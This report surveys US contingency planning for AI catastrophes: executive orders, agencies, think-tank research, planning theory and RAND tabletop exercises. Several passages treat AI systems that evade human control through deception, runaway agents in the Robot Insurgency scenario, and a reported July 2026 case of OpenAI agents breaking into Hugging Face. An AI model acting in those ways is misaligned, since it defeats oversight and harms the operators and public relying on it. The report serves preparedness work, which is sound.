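# US Government Contingency Planning for AI Catastrophes: Bioweapons, Attacks on Critical Infrastructure and Power-Seeking AI

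## Who plans for AI emergencies in Washington

Officials in several federal agencies do part of the US planning for disasters that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause or worsen, and researchers at think tanks do much of the rest. They concentrate on three dangers. People could use AI to make biological weapons or to attack the computers that keep power, water and hospitals running. An AI system could also start to gather resources and influence that its operators never meant it to have, or escape their control.

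A contingency plan sets out in advance who will do what if an emergency happens. Governments keep such plans for hurricanes, pandemics and nuclear accidents. A rule that keeps a company from releasing a dangerous AI model makes an emergency less likely, while a contingency plan assumes that the emergency has happened. In practice, prevention and contingency planning overlap, because officials need a warning to activate a plan, and some of the earliest warnings about AI come from the tests developers use to decide whether to release a model.

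### The basic terms

Congress has defined AI broadly, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. A spam filter qualifies. Emergency planners worry about a much smaller group, the frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. (A model is the trained program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT.)

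Officials who want to write rules about frontier models have to define which models count, because the frontier keeps moving. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), used both size and danger. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that had at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or would do so after easy modification. President Donald Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has no size test. It defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

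An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might give a model a hundred pieces of software with known flaws and count how many it finds, or put it in a staged situation where it could benefit from cheating and see whether it does. Red-teaming is a type of evaluation in which testers act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave.

Safeguards are the measures a developer takes to keep a model from doing harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, watching accounts for suspicious use, or restricting who gets access. Under Biden's order, a model with dangerous abilities met the definition even if its developer released it with safeguards. That rule is sensible for an emergency planner because safeguards can fail, and someone who has a copy of a model's files can often remove them with further training.

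### Misuse by people and AI that acts on its own

The 2023 order gives all three dangers as examples of what a dual-use foundation model might do. Such a model might make it much easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". People who plan for AI emergencies focus on biological weapons because a contagious agent multiplies by itself and a small group could do enormous damage with it. They also focus on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, banking, hospitals and communications whose failure would endanger the country.

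Biological and cyber attacks are usually cases of deliberate misuse, in which a person uses AI as a tool to cause harm. Planners can therefore think in familiar terms about suspects, motives, deterrence and arrest. Trump's June 2026 order presupposes a human culprit when it directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer".

An emergency caused by power-seeking AI may have no human culprit. The system acts against the wishes of the people who run it, and they may be law-abiding and as surprised as anyone. Responders would have to find and stop every running copy of the system, probably with the developer's help, because arresting someone would not end the emergency. The two kinds of case can overlap. A criminal could set an AI agent (a model that takes actions by itself, such as running programs) on a target and then lose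 control of it. In the first hours of a serious cyberattack, investigators might not know whether they faced a person, a runaway system or both.

### The agencies

No single department is responsible for every kind of AI emergency. In January 2025, Trump wrote in the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025) that threats to national security often do not fit the categories that individual departments exist to handle. Such problems go to the National Security Council (NSC), which is formally a meeting of Cabinet-level officials chaired by the president. Harvard's Belfer Center describes two committees beneath it. The Principals Committee, also Cabinet-level but usually chaired by the national security adviser, completes recommendations for the president and tries to settle the larger disputes between departments before they reach him. The Deputies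 Committee is one level below. An AI emergency that involved several departments would very likely come before the NSC or one of these committees.

The government's testing centre for AI models is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. NIST describes the centre as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing (*Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

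Two agencies do most of the cyber work. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the military, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Its director also decides which models count as covered frontier models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, handles civilian cybersecurity. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but it can mostly only advise and assist the companies and local bodies that run critical infrastructure. Some of these operators are small, such as the rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities that the June 2026 order lists as examples of operators that need better access to defensive tools.

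The Energy Department's main role comes through its national laboratories, some of which design the country's nuclear weapons and operate some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Their staff are among the few people who can lawfully check whether an AI model can provide dangerous information about building a nuclear weapon. The laboratories are also central to the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to build an AI platform for science using federal data and computing power, CIO Dive reported. The Department of Health and Human Services would handle much of the response to an outbreak, natural or deliberate. Its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention investigates outbreaks, and its Food and Drug Administration decides which tests, drugs and vaccines doctors may use in an emergency before full approval.

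Recent official documents also call the Defense Department the Department of War, an older name it has used as a secondary title since an executive order of September 5, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

### The researchers around the government

Much of the thinking about AI emergencies happens outside the civil service, among government-adjacent researchers, who work at think tanks, contractors or national laboratories and whose work is meant for officials. Busy officials seldom have time to study events that may never happen, but these researchers do, and they can usually publish what they find. They cannot give orders, though, and without a security clearance they have to guess what the classified plans contain.

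RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in California, is the oldest think tank doing this work on a large scale. It grew out of an Air Force project in the 1940s and still runs federally funded research centres. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington defence think tank whose staff have often moved into senior Pentagon posts. The Institute for Security and Technology, a smaller group in the San Francisco Bay Area, became known in 2021 for its task force on ransomware, the software criminals use to lock a victim's data until they are paid.

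Two other organizations worked on nuclear weapons before AI. Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, and former senator Sam Nunn set up the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in 2001, and it now works on both biological and nuclear dangers. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded the Federation of American Scientists in 1945. Today it writes short, practical policy proposals for officials and Congress.

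The government has begun to prepare for times when it may need this outside expertise. A national security memorandum that Trump signed in June 2026 provides for a reserve of top non-governmental experts, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

### From the 2023 order to the security turn of 2026

Federal policy on these dangers has changed direction twice in three years. Biden's order of October 30, 2023 put safety and security first among its eight principles and called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems before they are used. Within days the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute to do some of that testing.

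Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term, and three days later signed a replacement about removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The administration kept the institute but removed the word "safety" from its name that June. In July the White House published its *AI Action Plan*, which describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The plan's three pillars are faster innovation, more infrastructure such as data centres, and international diplomacy and security. Trump again justified AI policy in terms of leadership and "dominance across many domains" in a December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

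The government continued to examine AI risks after revoking Biden's order in 2025, and it left the testing centre in place. When the Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, the centre assessed it. But the stated purpose of this work had changed. Security now meant beating competitors and finding hidden dangers in their products at least as much as guarding against accidents at home.

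The second change came in June 2026, when Trump issued an executive order and a national security memorandum. In the order, he wrote that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations", and set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government early access to the most capable models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) linked the order to fears of AI-enabled cyberattacks and reported that it asks for no more than 30 days of access, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The memorandum replaced one of Biden's and directed agencies to ensure that no company or other outside body can, without prior approval, disable or alter an AI system that American troops depend on.

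In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal…*, 2026). Eight days later, Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House, after what a White House official described as coordination problems with the Commerce Department (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

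Official attention has returned unevenly. The 2023 order named all three dangers, but the June 2026 order covers only cyberattacks. NIST says that CAISSI will focus on "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The list isn't presented as complete, but it doesn't include AI systems that evade human control. Anyone who wants the government to plan for that danger now has less official text to cite than in 2023.

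### Why federal documents say "super intelligence"

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order Trump signed on September 29, 2026, directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that statutes keep their wording, as do existing regulations, contracts and grants until they are amended.

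The order gives "super intelligence" the definition Congress wrote for AI, as Giella (2026) showed in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, so the federal term covers even a spam filter. Researchers and AI companies usually write "superintelligence" as one word and use it to mean a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities in nearly every field. The difference matters most in writing about loss of control, where authors often mean the hypothetical kind.

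The definition may still change. Trump gave the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition of super intelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*), but Congress would have to pass it.

Both "super intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" are still in use. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that the department extended the new wording to emails, speeches and job titles but left legal language and historical records alone. NIST had retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence* by the day after the order, but its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, kept its name. Giella found that half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence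 for science" still had "AI" in their titles. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicts that Congress will mostly do the same.

The new wording also appears in the technical literature. In November 2026 NIST asked for public comment on a CAISSI draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift means how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than with the other resources they already have. Papers from outside the government call SI-driven uplift "AI uplift".

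## The argument for planning before a crisis

People who write a contingency plan don't have to believe that the emergency will happen. A good flood plan is still good if the river never floods, whereas a forecast of how likely a flood is, or when it will come, looks worse if it turns out to be wrong. Rich Girven, who works on RAND's crisis exercises, describes their goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

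A contingency plan also differs from a regulation in that it can go unused for years, while companies must obey a regulation from the day it takes effect. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) relies on this difference when it recommends contingency planning so that officials can act quickly if an AI risk materialises, but warns against burdensome rules in the meantime. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, likewise want the government to build up its ability to regulate now and to use it only if the need becomes clear. A rule that officials draft in advance and hold back for a crisis has features of both a plan and a regulation.

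A general strategy sets long-term priorities. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that, however AI develops, the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. A president might adopt that strategy, but officials on duty in a crisis would still need specific instructions.

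### The parts of a plan

Suppose officials want to prepare for a foreign government stealing a powerful AI model's weights (its parameters), which would let that government run a copy. They begin by writing a scenario, a short account of the theft that describes what the model can do, who took it and how the company noticed. They choose indicators, which are observable signs that the danger is growing or has arrived, such as a large unexplained transfer of data from the company's servers. They also set a trigger, the point at which the plan takes effect, such as when the company confirms that someone outside has a copy.

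The playbook lists the steps for this kind of event and who takes each one, including who tells the president and who warns the operators of power grids and hospitals. Each step needs a capability, such as trained staff, equipment or legal authority. In a rehearsal, the people responsible for the steps practise them and find out which ones don't work.

The event that triggers a contingency plan need not be a disaster. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked senators what the government would do if a company announced a forthcoming model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of people in the field. Some reports also combine parts of a plan. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the scenarios in RAND's exercises as both acute crises and "signposts" on a path to a future that AI has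 transformed, so one event serves as scenario and indicator. A later report in the same series, by Shenk and colleagues, proposes capabilities, such as better early warning of disease outbreaks, together with playbooks for using them.

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, offer a general method for finding out what a plan needs. It has five steps:

1. Name a threat.
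2. Write a plausible scenario for it.
3. List the ways the government could detect it.
4. List the ways the government could prevent it or respond.
5. Look for gaps.

They applied the method to loss of control, the theft of model weights, and users who bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

In Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario, a company uses its AI to speed up its own AI research, first two- or threefold and then, with the next model, tenfold. Some employees worry about national security but don't know whom in government to contact, or whether anyone would take them seriously. To help close this gap, Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency, regular interviews at frontier companies, and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. They also want a dedicated emergency unit, agreed triggers and regular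 drills. Their idea of preparedness is broader than contingency planning because it includes protecting model weights from theft.

### The case, premise by premise

The argument for doing this work now has five premises:

1. AI could cause sudden and very large harm.
2. Nobody can predict what form the harm will take or when it will come.
3. The government will therefore make much of its AI policy in reaction to crises.
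4. Preparation makes those reactions better.
5. Preparation costs little next to the harm.

This argument combines several authors' views, though *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) makes much of the same case.

### Sudden and very large harm

Speed and scale matter because US disaster response relies on help from unaffected areas, such as crews and supplies from states that a hurricane missed. Small Wars Journal (2026) published a warning that an AI-enabled attack could cause crises in many regions at once, in which case communities would have to help themselves.

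Some researchers expect the damage to come slowly instead. Benjamin Boudreaux told a RAND panel that he was concerned not about "a sudden, immediate event" but about harms that worsen over time, as with climate change. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) uses the category "hot mess" for futures in which AI turns out very badly without any single event or cause, and guesses that a bad outcome would belong there.

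*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026) focuses more on frequent, medium-sized accidents. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are "normal" in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and which leave little slack for catching errors. Companies are now putting fast, unpredictable AI agents into such systems, so Jackson expects damaging incidents to continue even if people take precautions. In earlier work, he and David Frelinger described plausible AI incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more, all well short of a national catastrophe.

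The argument requires only that sudden catastrophe be a serious possibility, even if other outcomes are more likely. But it applies much less widely if Boudreaux is right, because a slow decline may never meet the conditions for activating a plan. Contingency planning is better suited to the accidents Jackson describes, since officials would use their plans often and could correct them each time.

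### Unknown form and date

*Radical Optionality* notes that experts disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, what form it will take and what risks it will pose. Some have still given dates. Wasil and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who told senators in 2023 that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. Even if this forecast of what attackers would be able to do was correct, officials could not tell from it when, or whether, anyone would attack.

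The argument for planning assumes that planners know the main kinds of danger but not the particulars. If they couldn't describe an event at all, they couldn't write a playbook for it. This assumption seems about right for AI. Biden named all three dangers in his 2023 executive order, and researchers have since written fairly detailed accounts of how each might unfold.

### Policy made in reaction

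Chorev and Predd describe how events overturned the plans of three presidents. George W. Bush meant to reduce American commitments abroad until the attacks of September 11, 2001. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when revolutions across the Arab world drew him back. Joe Biden wanted "stable and predictable" relations with Moscow so that he could concentrate on China, but then Russia invaded Ukraine. They argue that officials could see many of the underlying forces in advance but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult ways events might unfold.

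*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same argument about international rules. Governments agreed on nuclear safety norms after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster and stricter banking rules after the 2007–08 financial crisis, although experts had long understood both risks. But all three of its detailed case studies are crises, so they can't show how often governments act without one.

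Governments make much of their policy after a crisis, but not all of it. In 1987 they agreed to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer before many people had felt any harm, though the discovery of the ozone hole two years earlier had alarmed the public. Biden issued his AI order before any AI disaster. Trump revoked it within 15 months, which might suggest that AI rules made in calm times don't last, but the change of party explains the revocation equally well.

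### Whether preparation helps

Legislators in a hurry tend to use proposals that already exist. gabsherm's *The Pre-Positioning Problem* gives three American examples. Treasury officials had drafted a bank rescue proposal months before the 2008 collapse, and it set the terms of the negotiation. After the 2020 SolarWinds hack, Congress passed a cyber incident reporting law that drew heavily on recommendations an expert commission had published nine months before the hack came to light. Within weeks of September 11, surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act.

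These cases are good evidence that prepared measures pass, but much weaker evidence that they are wise. As gabsherm concedes, the 2008 proposal had flaws.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from their case studies that governance after a crisis works best when it can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. Chatham House, which published their work, adds that crises seldom create new mechanisms and more often put existing ones to use. Aid organisations built one such mechanism between disasters. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* reports that, after a poor response to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, they set up a system in which a lead agency takes charge of each kind of help, such as shelter or health.

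There is little evidence from AI itself that planning ahead helps. *You (Yes You) Need a February 2020 Checklist for AI Policy* urges readers to prepare for a moment when AI suddenly becomes the world's most important issue, as COVID-19 did. It cites secondhand reports that this kind of planning helped people respond when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, but those reports came from people who already liked the idea.

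Planners can also prepare for the wrong event. Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls* gives the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France finished in 1938 to stop a broad infantry assault like those of the First World War. In 1940 German motorised forces went round it through the Ardennes. A detailed AI playbook could become just as outdated, and sooner.

Planners can guard against this by putting general-purpose measures first, such as an up-to-date contact list, agreement about who decides, and officials who understand the models. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* calls investments "no regret" if they would benefit society whether or not a new risk materialises. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) describes a forum in the US Capitol where participants looked for government actions of the same kind.

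### What a plan would have to achieve

Planning can be worth its cost even if it reduces the expected loss from a catastrophe only slightly, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a planning programme costs $20 million a year and that the catastrophe it covers would cost $500 billion. If the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening in any year, the expected loss is $5 billion a year. The programme pays for itself if it cuts that loss by 0.4%, or $20 million, by making the catastrophe either less likely or less damaging.

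In general, the necessary cut is the programme's cost divided by the expected loss, so it grows as the probability falls.

| Yearly probability | Expected yearly loss | Cut needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5 billion | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | $500 million | 4% |
| 0.01% | $50 million | 40% |
| 0.004% | $20 million | 100% |

If the annual probability is below 0.004%, or one in 25,000, even a perfect plan would not be worth its cost. In a 2025 RAND report, Jackson and Frelinger apply similar logic to AI, exploring what must be true for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs.

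The calculation shows how much the programme must reduce the loss to justify its cost, but not whether it would. Even a 0.4% reduction needs evidence, because a plan that nobody can carry out would not reduce the loss at all. The $20 million also covers only writing and rehearsing the plans. Stockpiles and spare equipment would add to the cost, as would a false alarm that led officials to shut down a useful service.

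The $500 billion figure, however, is a single estimate of the cost of one event. It does not settle how to value deaths, and it omits Jackson's many smaller accidents and the political aftermath. CNAS fears a public backlash like the one after the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which in its view set back nuclear energy for decades. A programme that breaks even may also be a worse use of money than something else the government could fund.

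### Unknown probabilities

A sceptic can point out that nobody knows whether the yearly probability is 1% or 0.01%, and that the reduction in risk a plan must achieve differs a hundredfold between the two. Some planners reply that they don't need the estimate. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* recommends robust decision making, a method in which analysts generate thousands of scenarios and look for policies that perform well in almost all of them.

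Wasil and colleagues base their case for planning on "plausibility, not certainty". They list five assumptions, including that AI could rapidly speed up AI research and that developers may be unable to control the goals of AI agents. They argue that if even one is true, the country faces risks worth preparing for. Mitre and Predd argue in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that assuming AGI won't come would expose the United States and humanity to an unacceptable risk of being "intellectually bankrupt" if it does.

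Neither reply quite works, because officials can think of far more plausible catastrophes than they have staff to plan for. To choose among them, officials must judge which are more likely or worse, and that requires rough probabilities. They can make do with less precision, though. A cheap, general measure that might cut losses by a few percent is worth having whether the probability of a catastrophe is 1% or 0.1%, but officials need a much better argument for an elaborate plan that covers one narrow scenario.

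### Fantasy documents

A written plan can be useless. The sociologist Lee Clarke called such plans "fantasy documents" in his 1999 book *Mission Improbable*. He argued that companies and agencies write them for disasters they can't control, and that the plans reassure everybody but have no chance of success.

Clarke got the idea in Alaska while studying the response to the 1989 oil spill from an Exxon tanker. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, he recalls learning at the public library in Valdez that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. The oil industry, meanwhile, claimed it could deal with a spill of 8.4 million gallons.

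Its documents projected what would happen to a hypothetical 4,000 barrels during the clean-up. Weathering and evaporation would remove 400, skimmers would collect 1,000, and another 1,000 would disperse. Crews would recover 1,500 of the 1,600 that reached the shore, bringing the total recovered to 2,500 barrels, or about 63%. Clarke would call 20% a success, and he writes that no response to a spill on open water had ever achieved it. The planners had applied assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where clean-up can work, to a huge spill. Government officials signed off without requiring realistic tests.

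Clarke and Perrow describe a similar problem at the Shoreham nuclear power station, where planners had little or no experience to draw on. People planning for AI catastrophes are in the same position, since none has happened. They will be tempted to adapt plans for hurricanes and ordinary cyberattacks, which may fail for reasons given in *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*: AI can act faster than people can respond, and investigators may struggle to trace an incident to its cause. A playbook in which senior officials meet within four hours is a fantasy document if the damage takes 20 minutes.

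Clarke still wants people to plan. In *Worst Cases* (2005) he argues for thinking more about the worst that could happen, and for focusing on consequences more than probabilities. In his essay on the Gulf he calls planning for the worst "hard but not impossible". Before the BP oil spill, for instance, the industry could have studied a 1979 blowout in the same gulf, in which the same kind of safety device failed and oil flowed for nearly ten months.

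People planning for AI catastrophes can follow that advice by checking each step against something that has happened, such as a smaller AI incident, and by writing down what they cannot do. The drills that Wasil and colleagues recommend would help if officials changed the plan after a drill went badly, but they might not. In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, Birkland (2009) argues that "lessons learned" reports are often fantasy documents too, which authorities produce to prove they have done something.

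### Present harms and prevention

Vivid scenarios may also distract from harms AI is already causing. On the same panel as Boudreaux, Jonathan Welburn spoke about inequality, which no emergency unit could handle. But Whittlestone argues in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that crisis preparedness makes sense regardless of one's views on extreme risks, because AI could soon make attacks on critical infrastructure more frequent and severe.

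Her reply holds for a plan that a hospital could use in any cyberattack, but it is less convincing for a plan about a runaway superintelligence, little of which would be useful for anything else. The scarce resource for such a plan is senior officials' time, which the $20 million in the example does not measure.

Other critics would spend the money on prevention, and for some disasters they have a strong case. Responders can't recall a contagious agent once it has spread, and Wasil and colleagues themselves warn that a theft of model weights could seriously undermine the government's ability to respond. But *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes the effectiveness of legal and policy safeguards as also uncertain, and uses the judgement of 24 experts to identify the most promising. If Jackson is right about normal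 accidents, some failures will get past any safeguard. It therefore makes sense to put most of the money into prevention where harm is irreversible, and more into response where people can repair the damage.

A response plan might weaken prevention. Clarke and Perrow argue that organisations use plans to justify increasingly complex systems to themselves and others. An AI company could cite the government's plan as a reason to release a riskier model.

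### Measures waiting for a crisis

The PATRIOT Act is also a warning about preparing proposals in advance, because a frightened Congress passed measures that had lacked support in calmer times. Whittlestone suggests something similar for AI, which is to draft blueprints for regulation that is out of reach today but might pass after an incident. Opponents could fairly call that a way to avoid democratic debate. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, worries about security measures that put frontier AI in the hands of intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees".

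Defenders of advance planning answer that frightened legislators will pass something anyway. Wilkinson and colleagues write that past crises have not reliably produced good governance, but have frequently produced "governance of some kind". If careful people have no text ready, legislators will use someone else's. This is a good reason to prepare, but it applies equally to every lobby and faction, including those Leicht fears.

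The better protection is in how the measures are written. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to define in advance the conditions that would activate crisis powers, and to make those powers subject to democratic accountability. Leicht would divide authority between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outside bodies. Expiry dates offer less protection than they seem to. Congress set many of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers to lapse at the end of 2005, then made most of them permanent in 2006. Planners can avoid part of the problem by keeping draft laws separate from playbooks that use agencies' existing powers, and by publishing the drafts early enough for opponents to argue against them.

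## What tabletop exercises can and cannot show

A tabletop exercise is a rehearsal in which participants play decision-makers in an invented crisis and discuss what they would do. They take no real action, such as disconnecting a network or telephoning an ambassador. Planners like these exercises because they are cheap and can cover events that have never happened.

RAND runs the best-documented series of tabletop exercises about AI. The exercises use a format called "The Day After", which RAND researchers first applied to the spread of nuclear weapons. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes how they adapted it in the 1990s to attacks on computer networks, with senior national security figures and people from the telecommunications industry as players.

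### The Day After method

*Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI version. RAND invites ten to 16 people with relevant careers and knowledge to play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, who has called the meeting. Someone playing the Treasury secretary defends the Treasury's interests but need not imitate the real secretary. The game lasts two hours and needs no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many groups.

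The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players using public information and invented intelligence reports. The players ask questions, decide what the United States should try to achieve, discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend a course to the president. In the second turn, the situation changes, usually for the worse, and the players repeat these steps. The facilitator then asks what they think of their earlier decisions. Some groups also consider what could have prevented the crisis.

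A notetaker records what the players say they need, and also what their discussion implies they need. RAND analysts who watched the game later compare the notes from several runs and write an after-action report built around three lists:

- key issues, the questions on which the players' decisions depended, such as who launched an attack
- capabilities that the players wanted and didn't have
- playbooks that someone would have to write before a real crisis.

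By October 2025 the team had run 52 games using nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven. At two hours each, the games averaged about 13 players. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. The published reports cover four runs of Robot Insurgency, about runaway AI agents, and ten of Viral Uplift, in which Shenk and colleagues presented 119 participants with a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. Another scenario, Cyber Surprise, concerns AI-enabled hacking. The largest report, by Shenk, Girven and colleagues (2026), covers 26 games about economic and social disruption, which RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026.

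### Two Moonshots

RAND's first after-action report covered six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company announces that it has passed a performance threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

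The players had to decide whether to believe either claim, and Predd and colleagues report that the players wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. The players also argued about what was holding American companies back. Many recommended investment and looser energy rules, and some saw opportunities to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

The players disagreed most deeply about what would follow if China built AGI first. Some thought that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage. They favoured aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures, and they were more willing to consider measures that might destabilise relations with Beijing. Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity than about falling behind were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding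 with China.

A real Principals Committee might well divide in the same way, and better intelligence would only partly help. Testers could find out whether the company's model had passed its threshold, but the president would still have to decide how to weigh a Chinese lead against a danger to everyone. The players' sense of how much time they had also depended on what each of them meant by AGI, a problem officials could easily avoid by agreeing on a definition now.

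### The exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

RAND Europe has used the same method with serving officials abroad, in a programme with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session in each of three countries. Fifteen to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer.

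The officials lost time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a serious incident that the cyber agencies could handle, because nobody had agreed in advance on what would count as a national crisis. They had no reliable way to measure FlowGPT's abilities, so they had to rely on the developer's account. They also had no baseline assessment of which public systems were most exposed, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had failed to govern a company it had funded.

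In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The government had some leverage over FlowGPT's developer but almost none over the people using this model. The officials turned to protecting critical infrastructure and working with other countries, and debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with close allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries. International negotiations were too slow to help much once the crisis had begun.

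Participants wanted some inexpensive remedies, including agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis and specific advice to the most exposed organisations, which they found more useful than a general warning or silence. Shamir and colleagues add that governments could use public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information from developers.

Both the European officials and the Two Moonshots players depended on a company's description of its own model. This is better evidence than the same result from a second American group would be, because the Europeans had different jobs, governments and crises. But the two exercises were not fully independent, because RAND helped design both.

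### Rehearsals inside AI companies

AI companies run their own exercises, which the public cannot see. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut people off from banking, the internet or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI said it holds preparedness exercises and does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

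The executives were preparing for a public and political revolt as much as for the damage. They assumed that Democrats would gain strength in the November 2026 midterm elections and move fast to shut AI down. They planned mainly to educate members of Congress, so that the companies could influence the laws legislators turned to after a disaster. This tactic of having proposals ready is the same one gabsherm found in the history of the PATRIOT Act, but here the industry is using it.

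A company has good reason to rehearse for hostile hearings, but that rehearsal does little to help a water utility. The government would also need the developer's engineers to help it stop a runaway AI system, and neither side can test that cooperation by practising alone.

### What a game proves

A single run of a game can reveal a gap. If a serving deputy secretary cannot say which office would order a data centre to disconnect, the government has a problem, however other groups of players perform. The same failure by a junior analyst playing the deputy secretary is much weaker evidence, because the real one might know the answer or have a classified plan that covers it. In the four runs of Robot Insurgency, 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials. One group had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

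A view expressed in all four runs of an exercise could still be one that fewer than half of all groups would express. Suppose the four groups were a random sample of all the groups that might have played, and 47% of all those groups would express the view. The chance that all four sampled groups would express it is 0.47⁴, or about 5%. With the usual 95% confidence, a statistician could therefore conclude only that at least 47% of all groups would express the view.

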